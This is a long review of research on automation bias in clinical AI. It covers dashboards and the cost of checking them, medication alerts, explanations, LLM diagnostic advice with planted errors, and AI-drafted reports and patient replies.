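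Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but they gave that opinion afterwards. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link. None of the participants had used heatmaps for image analysis before, and one found it confusing that the marked parts often bore no relation to the image.

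Some of the gains may have come from following the AI more often, not from understanding it better. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, far lower than the participants', so almost anything that moved them towards its estimates would have helped. One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98% once the explanations appeared, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another, who said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. If the AI had been less accurate than the participants, the explanations would probably have hurt the first person and helped the second.

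## Dashboards: too much information and the cost of checking

Dashboard software calculates a risk score from measurements in different parts of the patient's record, so a physician who doubts the score has to find them. This takes more work than checking a heatmap, which a radiologist can compare with the X-ray underneath it.

A sepsis dashboard in an intensive care unit might list 20 patients. The row for bed 7 shows a risk score of 34 out of 100, a trend line that climbs from 22 overnight, and coloured bars for the factors that contributed most: a fast heart rate, a high white cell count and high creatinine, which is a sign of poor kidney function. An amber alert flashes beside a recommendation to repeat a blood test within two hours. But this patient has been on dialysis for years, so their creatinine is always high and is poor evidence of sepsis. The physician has to leave the dashboard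 and read the notes to find this out.

### When a check is worth making

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to check an AI output against independent evidence. A clinician gains from checking when:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × harm avoided > cost of checking

Comparing the harm of a missed diagnosis with the time spent checking requires a common unit, such as minutes of the physician's work. Suppose the patient in bed 12 has a low score but still has a 1% chance of having sepsis. Reviewing the record takes four minutes and would reveal the sepsis, if present, 60% of the time. The physician would accept 1,000 minutes of extra work to spare a patient the harm of late treatment. The expected gain from checking is 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 6 minutes, which is more than the four minutes the review takes.

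A crowded screen changes two of the terms. The physician now needs eight minutes to find the relevant measurements, and is only half as likely to notice the one that matters:

| Situation | AI wrong | Check finds the error | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear screen | 1% | 60% | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Crowded screen | 1% | 30% | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Clear screen, more accurate AI | 0.2% | 60% | 1.2 minutes | 4 minutes |

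Either change alone would have made the check a poor use of time. Across 20 patients, the crowded screen also raises total checking time from 80 to 160 minutes, which few physicians could spare on a night shift.

The last row shows why people check accurate software less, and why that is sometimes reasonable. If the AI is wrong for only one in 500 patients with low scores, the physician should probably spend those four minutes on someone else. But physicians rarely know the error rate for patients like the one in front of them, and it may be much higher for unusual patients than for the average one.

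More information can make a score easier to check. For example, a trend line could show that the score jumped because somebody mistyped a temperature. But extra items do harm when they take time to read and don't help the physician judge the score.

### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies of people working with automated aids, six of them in health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the aid's output in each task. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, although many researchers had believed it occurred only during multitasking. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and were complex to verify. This fits the explanation that people check an aid's output less when checking takes more effort, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and few of the studies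 reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients, choosing from a list of drugs for each. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In three scenarios the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In another three it missed the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one, and in the remaining three it was switched off. The students could look up any drug in a built-in reference.

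| Software | Missed the dangerous drug | Withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 40.8 percentage points, more than the 28.7 points that wrong software added. On that measure alone, the software would reduce errors unless it was wrong for more than about 59% of dangerous drugs. The students' excessive trust was somewhat understandable, because the researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate, though occasionally incorrect, when the software failed in half of the scenarios where it was on.

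Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, re-examined six of the nine scenarios to see how much the students had checked. When students used the drug reference at all, they spent 34% of their time in it with the software off, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with wrong ones. Reading less was sensible when a correct alert had already identified the problem. But students with wrong alerts were also less likely than those working without software to open the page on the dangerous drug, and students who didn't open it missed the danger more often.

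With the software off, 35% of students missed the danger despite having opened the page that described it, and 46% did when the software was wrong. Even an easy check can therefore fail because the reader doesn't take in what is on the page.

Students spent less time reading about each drug when the list was longer. They spent 33.6% of their time in the reference when the list had three drugs and 19.5% when it had eight. Multiplying these shares by the median time per scenario gives roughly 55 seconds of reading for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 and 8 seconds per drug. These estimates are rough because the medians include scenarios in which students never opened the reference.

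### Too much mental effort, or too little

The students found the longer lists more demanding but made no more errors with them, and interrupting the students in the middle of a scenario made no clear difference. This suggests that overload didn't cause their automation bias. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed the dangerous drug had a lower cognitive load (the mental effort that a task demands) than those who caught it. Perhaps those who missed it had stopped trying to check because the software seemed to be doing it for them.

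Practising clinicians may face a different problem, cognitive overload. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, summarises interviews in which prescribers in a children's intensive care unit named cognitive load as the main contributor to prescribing errors. The students in the experiment had no time limit and no other patients waiting, so its results don't rule out that overload matters on a busy ward.

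Records from primary care also suggest that the relationship is nonlinear. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* estimated cognitive load from how clinicians used the electronic record. Clinicians were less likely to start an appropriate statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when engagement with the record was either low or high, though the pattern varied with the measure. The extra work on the computer may not be the cause, because complicated patients may both require more clicks and give a doctor more reasons to hesitate.

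Designers therefore can't be sure that reducing effort is a good goal. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports a crossover study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt less mental strain and more confidence, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If clinicians say a new dashboard is easier to use, it may have made checking take less effort, or they may be checking less.

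### Seeing inside the model

Developers add contributing factors to a dashboard so that clinicians can see why a score is high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. Their 3,800 participants, who were lay users rather than clinicians, estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone who used the model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, except in one case where two versions of the model disagreed. Some participants also saw the model's formula, which in the first experiment added $350,000 for each bathroom.

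One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. People who could see the formula had enough information to spot the error, but in the first two experiments their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the prediction.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, but showing the formula no longer had a clear effect when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

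Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload led people who were busy with the formula to overlook the strange layout. The effect of the message fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure what participants paid attention to. The message also asked participants to take the layout into account, so some may have lowered their estimates just to comply. A formula might also make a prediction seem more reasonable, although people who saw the formula didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments.

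The physician looking at bed 7 could make a similar mistake by studying the coloured bars and forgetting the dialysis. A physician knows much more about kidneys than the average participant knew about property and might spot the problem at once, but with 20 rows to get through, may not stop to ask why one bar is long.

### Explanations that are quicker to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people who didn't want to do the task didn't want to check either. In one experiment, participants answered questions about a passage with the help of an AI's written reasoning, which took about as much effort to read as the passage.

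In one study, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, participants accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for being right, which suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about when to put in effort.

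The mazes are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but they differ from diagnosis in an important way. Anyone who traces a proposed route can see whether it reaches the exit. If the sepsis dashboard links its score to high lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis, the physician can confirm the laboratory result in seconds. But lactate also rises after a seizure, and confirming the number doesn't show whether sepsis or a seizure raised it. The explanation makes the lactate result easy to check but may leave the diagnosis as hard to check as before.

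Paying participants also creates simpler incentives than those in a hospital. The participants lost money when they accepted a wrong answer, whereas a physician who skips a check saves their own time and puts the patient at risk. Most physicians care a great deal about that risk, but they must divide their time between patients, and a patient whose score is wrong looks no more urgent than the others.

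### Correct warnings that clinicians ignore

Frequent alerts can cause the opposite failure, alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss alerts, including correct ones, after seeing too many useless ones. *Evaluating Cognitive Load in Clinical Workflows Highlights Leverage Points* describes it as a well-documented result of prompts in electronic records, and Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera note that clinicians frequently override medication alerts. The students in their experiment overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous drug in only 8.3% of scenarios, but those alerts were rare and always concerned a serious danger, so the rate may be higher on a ward where alerts sound all day.

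By the same arithmetic, a physician who ignores new sepsis alerts because most are false is making a mistake. Even if only 8% of alerts are correct (a low positive predictive value), looking into a new one takes four minutes and brings an expected gain of 0.08 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 48 minutes. On the crowded screen, it takes eight minutes and the expected gain is still 24 minutes.

Repeated alerts are different. If the physician examined the patient an hour ago and found no sepsis, the chance that the next identical alert is correct might be only 0.5%. The expected gain is three minutes, which is less than the time another look would take. Dismissing that alert is reasonable, and so is dismissing the next one if nothing has changed. But by the fifth alert the patient's blood pressure may have dropped, and a physician used to dismissing the alert may not notice.

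A high override rate is weak evidence that clinicians rely on software too little, because it doesn't show how many of the dismissed alerts were correct or whether the clinician already had good reason to discount them. The same physician can also rely on the software too little and too much in one night, by dismissing a correct alert for bed 7 and taking the lack of an alert for bed 12 as proof that the patient there is fine.

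### Experiments with clinical displays

Some of the best evidence that layout matters comes from displays without AI advice. *Cognitive Ergonomics*, a review of ways to reduce mental workload in clinics, describes an eye-tracking study in which anaesthesia staff gave most of their attention to a few of the 15 areas on the patient monitor, including blood pressure and the heart's electrical activity. In another study, anaesthesia staff handled simulated emergencies using either a standard monitor or a human-like avatar that displayed the patient's data. The avatar raised the probability of identifying the cause by 78% in relative terms, so a clinician with a 40% chance on the standard monitor would have about a 71% chance with the avatar.

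These participants were clinicians, and the result suggests that designers can make the same measurements much easier to interpret. But the display didn't offer a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether a clearer layout would help clinicians reject a wrong diagnosis.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which general practitioners assessed patients' cancer risk with an AI's help. On average, the doctors moved about 54% of the way from their initial estimate towards the AI's (a weight of advice of 0.54), the same as the pathologists under time pressure. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. The larger shift isn't necessarily over-reliance, because the AI may have been more accurate than the doctors.

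Mental health dashboards raise the cost of checking further, because the evidence behind a score may be an entire interview. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, built a dashboard that combines questionnaire results with a patient's voice, words, facial expressions and gaze. The software rates depression from 0 to 4 and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from 0 to 2, then merges them:

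risk = 100 × (0.6 × depression ÷ 4 + 0.4 × PTSD ÷ 2)

A patient with the highest depression rating and no PTSD gets a risk score of 60, and a patient with a depression rating of 1 and the highest PTSD rating gets 55. The two patients need different care, but a psychologist who sorted a list by risk would find them close together. The separate ratings distinguish them, though the psychologist would still have to listen to the recording or read the transcript to judge whether either rating was right.

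Cenacchi and colleagues tested this dashboard with simulated clinicians, not real psychologists. They wrote rules for how the simulated clinicians accepted or changed the AI's ratings, then ran 480,000 simulations based on 276 interviews. They report that adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. However, one of their rules turns an unlikely override into an acceptance, so that rule may have produced some of the increase. The simulations can help developers find faults in the software before a trial, but they are not evidence of how psychologists would behave.

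Even with real psychologists, a higher acceptance rate would not necessarily be an improvement. Someone who accepted every rating without opening a transcript would have a rate of 100% but would also accept every mistake.

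## Generated text: fluent answers, explanations and draft reports

A physician using a dashboard has to connect a risk score with the evidence for it, while generated text presents the two already connected. If the physician asked about a patient, a large language model (software that writes by predicting likely continuations of a text) might answer that sepsis is probable and cite the fast heart rate, high white cell count and high creatinine. The answer could be coherent and take 20 seconds to read, yet omit that the patient has been on dialysis for years, which could explain the high creatinine.

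### Why a wrong answer reads well

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and chooses one of the likely ones. This process is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false, so an answer with wrong facts usually still has correct grammar, medical vocabulary and a confident tone.

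Fluency has been a fair guide to competence in human writers. A student who doesn't understand a case tends to misuse terms or become vague at the difficult point, and senior doctors learn to look for this in students' notes. Few people could write like a doctor without knowing a good deal of medicine, but software now can. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," Sarah Preum said of a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

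A coherent explanation can also mislead by leaving out evidence against its diagnosis. Suppose a man of 58 has sudden, severe back pain after moving furniture, and the blood pressure in his left arm is much lower than in his right. That difference suggests a tear in the wall of the aorta, which can kill within hours. A model that diagnoses muscle strain can write a convincing paragraph about the furniture, the tender muscles and the normal heart tracing, and omit the blood pressures. A physician who reads it will find no contradiction, and so no reason to go back to the record and look for what is missing.

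Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Such a test would need to present the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in clumsy prose. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations raised students' confidence as much as correct ones did. This fits the idea, but the students saw no clumsy version for comparison. In *What's the Difference*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of polish by giving lay users spoken advice in a human-like or a machine-like voice, and found that it made no difference.

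### Longer answers and expressions of doubt

A language model's probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. A model that gives C only 50% may still write "The answer is C" and explain why, without showing the reader that probability.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They recruited 301 American adults online and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Some were multiple-choice questions from academic subjects and others were trivia. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

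When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Most of the information in the probabilities about which answers were right was therefore lost in the explanations.

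On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions makes this result less striking. The researchers had covered the whole range of model confidence, including many questions with low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do better than that might have been correct about chatbots in general. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for people's weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because that measure doesn't depend on how many answers were wrong.

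A second experiment varied the length of the model's explanation and the level of certainty expressed in its answer. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Participants, who lacked specialist knowledge, were more confident after short explanations than after none, and most confident after long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

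The wording of uncertainty also had a strong effect. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and participants' confidence rose in that order with all three models. People evidently understand such phrases, but in this experiment a model wrote "I am sure" because the researchers told it to, regardless of its internal probability.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that expresses its uncertainty more accurately. They kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "not sure" when that probability was low. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

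Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They chose the model's answer in 82% of responses across these experiments. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the user has no better one. A physician can often order a test, ask a colleague or wait a day, so wording that reflects the model's uncertainty might do more good in a clinic than it did here, though an experiment with lay users can't establish that. Such wording also depends on the model's internal probabilities being reasonably reliable, and the models in the multiple-choice experiments were overconfident.

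### Wrong advice for trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in a chatbot's advice to physicians. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they chose, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in each group consulted the recommendations.

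The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see the chatbot's unaltered recommendations and half to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know each physician's group scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

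These averages dilute the effect, because half of the cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If the physicians in that group did as well on those three cases as their colleagues, they must have scored about 62% on the other three:

(84.9 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 73.3

By that estimate, a planted error lowered performance by about 23 points on the case that contained it. The true effect could be larger or smaller, since a physician who noticed one error might also have begun to distrust good advice.

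The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. The same two scores would mean different things depending on how well the physicians would have done alone:

| Assumed score without AI | Effect of error-free advice | Effect of flawed advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +14.9 points | +3.3 points |
| 75% | +9.9 points | −1.7 points |
| 80% | +4.9 points | −6.7 points |

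In the first row, even the flawed advice helps on balance, and the groups differ because one received less help. The last row is the only one in which most of the gap comes from harm. The researchers conclude that the errors worsened performance by inducing automation bias. Some physicians probably accepted a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have rejected, but others may have failed to solve a hard case because they lacked good advice, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

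An earlier American trial did include a group without AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on similar written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with a language model and 74% with conventional resources alone, a difference that could be chance. The same review puts the model's own score 16 points above that of the group without AI, so the physicians who used the model apparently ignored a good deal of correct advice. The 74% is almost exactly what the group given flawed AI advice scored in Pakistan, but the match may mean nothing because the cases, the physicians and their training were different.

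Because the trial assigned physicians at random, its results show that the planted errors lowered the scores. This happened even though the physicians had 20 hours of training, could consult other references and were free to ignore the chatbot. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training made them more resistant. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of making trained physicians more selective. The unaltered recommendations were as fluent as the altered ones, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of fluency.

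### A bare answer, a ranked list or step-by-step reasoning

Some ways of presenting a model's diagnosis might make its errors easier to catch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to four groups of 23 to 30. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. For each case, they read a short description, viewed one or two CT or MRI images and typed a diagnosis in their own words.

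One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older model that accepts images as well as text, in one of three formats. The standard answer gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked differential listed five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a brief justification for each. The third format gave step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

| Format | Average length | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
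|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked differential | 209 words | 65% | 2.5 points |
| Step by step | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning is too large to put down to chance. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning, which they believe helps physicians recognise and correct the AI's mistakes. Their data on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI allow a test of that claim:

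| AI's advice | Standard answer | Ranked differential | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 80.0% of the ranked differentials, 30.4% of the step-by-step explanations and 30.6% of the standard answers. The gap between the first two fits the claim. But the standard answers contain hardly any reasoning, so the roughly 125 extra words of reasoning in the step-by-step explanations made no visible difference to how often radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis.

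Judging from the group sizes and percentages, this last comparison rests on four wrong diagnoses in one format and three in the other. These are too few to rule out a real advantage, but the experiment provides no evidence that showing the reasoning helped clinicians catch more errors than showing the answer alone.

The advantage over the standard answer, 7.2 points, has a simpler explanation. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a standard answer. The published percentages imply that radiologists adopted its right diagnoses about 92.4% of the time in the first format and 88.9% in the second. The difference in right answers on those cases alone is:

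(16 × 0.924 − 15 × 0.889) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.07

That is essentially the whole advantage. More than half of it comes from the one extra case the AI got right, and the rest from radiologists being more willing to follow correct advice. This willingness is a benefit, but it is different from catching errors and could become a drawback with a less accurate model.

Because the AI's accuracy differed between formats, Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, and the step-by-step group still performed best. When they instead kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked differential and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant. They note that this check discards the cases where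 advice made the most difference. Such high scores also suggest that the AI was right in nearly all of the remaining cases, which makes the check a poor test of whether radiologists notice mistakes.

The poor result for the ranked differential is more surprising, because doctors write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. But a doctor who reads a list without having had to search for the alternatives may assume that the search is over. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete. In one of their cases, a woman of 59 who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye's socket and tumours in her liver. The diagnosis was melanoma of the eye that had spread. The step-by-step output included this diagnosis, but the differential's five options began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma.

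The wrong diagnoses may also have been more believable in that format. The differential's first choice was wrong in seven cases, but in three of them the right diagnosis came second, so the first choice may have been close to correct. Radiologists who read the other formats judged a partly different set of mistakes. Length alone can't be the cause, since the step-by-step explanations were almost as long.

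These radiologists also differ from the medical students tested by Khanna and colleagues, who did worse with reasons than without them when the model's recommendation was wrong. An experienced radiologist can check a sentence about an image against the image, whereas the students had less to check the reasons against. The two tasks are too different to attribute the contrast to expertise alone.

### Draft radiology reports

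A clinician who consults a diagnostic chatbot reads its advice, then writes their own text and decides what to include. Drafting software writes the report first and leaves the clinician to edit it, so a wrong sentence stays in unless someone notices it and removes it.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, asked one qualified radiologist and two residents to report 20 chest CT scans each, starting from a draft for half of the scans. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and, as the researchers instructed, added one to three errors to half of the drafts. The errors imitated those of real drafting software, such as false findings and missed findings.

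The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in those that started from a draft and 0.38 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Acosta and colleagues did not report how many of the planted errors remained in the signed reports, but their figures give a rough upper limit. The 30 reports written from drafts contained about eight clinically significant errors in total, some of which the readers may have introduced. About 15 of those drafts had contained at least one planted error. The readers must therefore have removed many of the planted errors, unless a large share were too trivial to count.

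The comparison favours the drafts in one respect, because readers in the ordinary workflow also started from prewritten text. As is common in radiology, they edited a template that described every organ as normal. If a reader misses a tumour, the template's statement that there is no mass remains in the report. The experiment compared two kinds of editing, so it can't show how either affects a radiologist who would otherwise dictate from scratch.

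The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was real. Findings missing from the draft got no highlight, much like the unmarked cancers in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues. Acosta and colleagues call the work a pilot. It had three readers, and one took longer on average with the drafts. Four of the seven authors worked for a2z Radiology AI, which develops drafting software.

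Hospital results are encouraging but leave the same gap. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* followed radiologists who used AI drafts in practice and found that they worked more efficiently and that the quality of their reports did not fall. The study was not randomised and could not directly compare an edited draft with an independent report on the same image. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited drafts produced better reports than those who wrote their own (average quality scores of 4.36 versus 4.12). A senior radiologist then revised every report before the hospital issued it, which gave another chance to catch any remaining errors.

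Current drafts can be nearly as good as a radiologist's own work. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which evaluators accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They identified missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8% of their assessments, respectively. This similar quality doesn't make it safe to rely on a radiologist to edit the draft. A radiologist who misses the same findings as the software won't correct its omissions. One who misses different findings could catch many of the software's errors, but only by examining the image as if there were no draft.

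*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* is a reader study of brain MRI reports in which a language model suggested the impression, the concluding part of a report that gives the diagnosis. Across 500 readings, radiologists changed 128 of their diagnoses after seeing the suggestion, 104 from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. Their accuracy rose from about 77% to 93%, but those 24 changes accounted for most of the 34 diagnoses that were wrong at the end.

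### Draft notes and replies to patients

Text that no specialist will review again carries a different risk. Some clinics now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports editing data for 960 such notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%. These figures don't measure over-reliance, because an unedited note may be a good note that the doctor read carefully. *For the record*, a review of the same technology, warns that omissions are especially hard to spot in a draft because the reader has to notice what is missing.

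Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians leave errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 messages, each with an AI draft, and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with an error adequately.

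About 65% to 75% of the 20 physicians left each error in the reply they sent. If seven to nine of them sent a given draft unedited, at least four others edited it but left the error in, perhaps softening the greeting or adding a sentence about an appointment. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a clinician has checked the medical content, and a hospital that monitored safety by counting edited drafts would miss these cases. Of the physicians, 75% considered the drafts safe and 80% agreed that using them reduced mental effort.

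This result is far worse than the one for CT reports, but the two are hard to compare. The radiologists had the scan open and knew their task was to find abnormalities, whereas a physician answering messages may mainly be trying to clear the inbox. The physicians could also have been less careful than usual because the replies were simulated and nobody's health depended on them. But more than one draft in five was wrong, and such frequent errors might have made them more careful.

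Clinicians discard many of the drafts they receive. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. In a Dutch-language hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians began with the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but only about a quarter of the replies they sent (227) kept more than 10% of its wording. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use was low in real-world pilots and that almost every draft needed editing.

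When clinicians use few AI drafts, fewer patients can be affected by a bad one, but low use doesn't show that clinicians catch the errors in the drafts they keep. A clinician who rejects one draft because it is too long or too formal may accept a better-written one without checking whether the dose is right.

A randomised trial in ordinary care offers some evidence that physicians don't routinely copy a chatbot's text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. A computer program trained to tell the two apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But a program that looks for systematic differences could miss a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis once in 50 patients and wrote it up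 in their own words.

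## Specialists, non-specialists and lay users

When a dermatologist, a general physician and a patient read the same fluent explanation of why a mole is suspicious, not all of them can tell whether it is true. Expertise should protect people from wrong advice, but the word covers several things that don't always occur together. It can mean skill at making the diagnosis without help, years of clinical practice (perhaps on quite different problems), or knowledge of how the AI software works and fails.

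### Radiologists and other physicians reading X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, with written advice that was always correct, and the researchers analysed six of the cases. In half of the cases, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. Some participants believed that the advice came from an AI, and others believed that it came from an experienced radiologist.

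Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. When advice had arrows and was labelled as coming from AI, the non-specialists were right in 86.8% of cases. This was close to the 88.0% that radiologists achieved when advice had no arrows and was labelled as coming from a colleague.

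After statistical adjustment, radiologists' odds of answering correctly were 2.2 times those of the other physicians. The odds were also 1.34 times as high for each extra point of self-rated AI knowledge on a five-point scale. For a physician who would otherwise be right 85% of the time, those ratios correspond to being right about 93% and 88% of the time, respectively. Years of practice made no clear difference.

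This is limited evidence that skill and knowledge of AI both help, because all the advice was correct and Gaube and colleagues counted an answer as right whenever the physician agreed with it. A physician who agreed every time without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. Radiologists may have recognised good advice more often, and physicians who knew more about AI may simply have been more willing to accept it.

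The group's 2021 experiment used the same patients. Wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labelled as AI or human. The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but this did not make them less likely to be misled by it.

The label could also affect specialists' confidence. In the later experiment, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when they thought the advice came from an AI, with no clear gain in accuracy. The difference was only 0.06 points among the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may see an AI's agreement as independent confirmation because they assume it examines the image differently from a person.

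### Lay users judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that became a Nature Medicine article in August 2026, reports the largest comparison of lay users and physicians. The researchers ran the experiments in 2024. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI's errors were real, but the researchers selected the images so that it was right on ten of the 12 and wrong on two.

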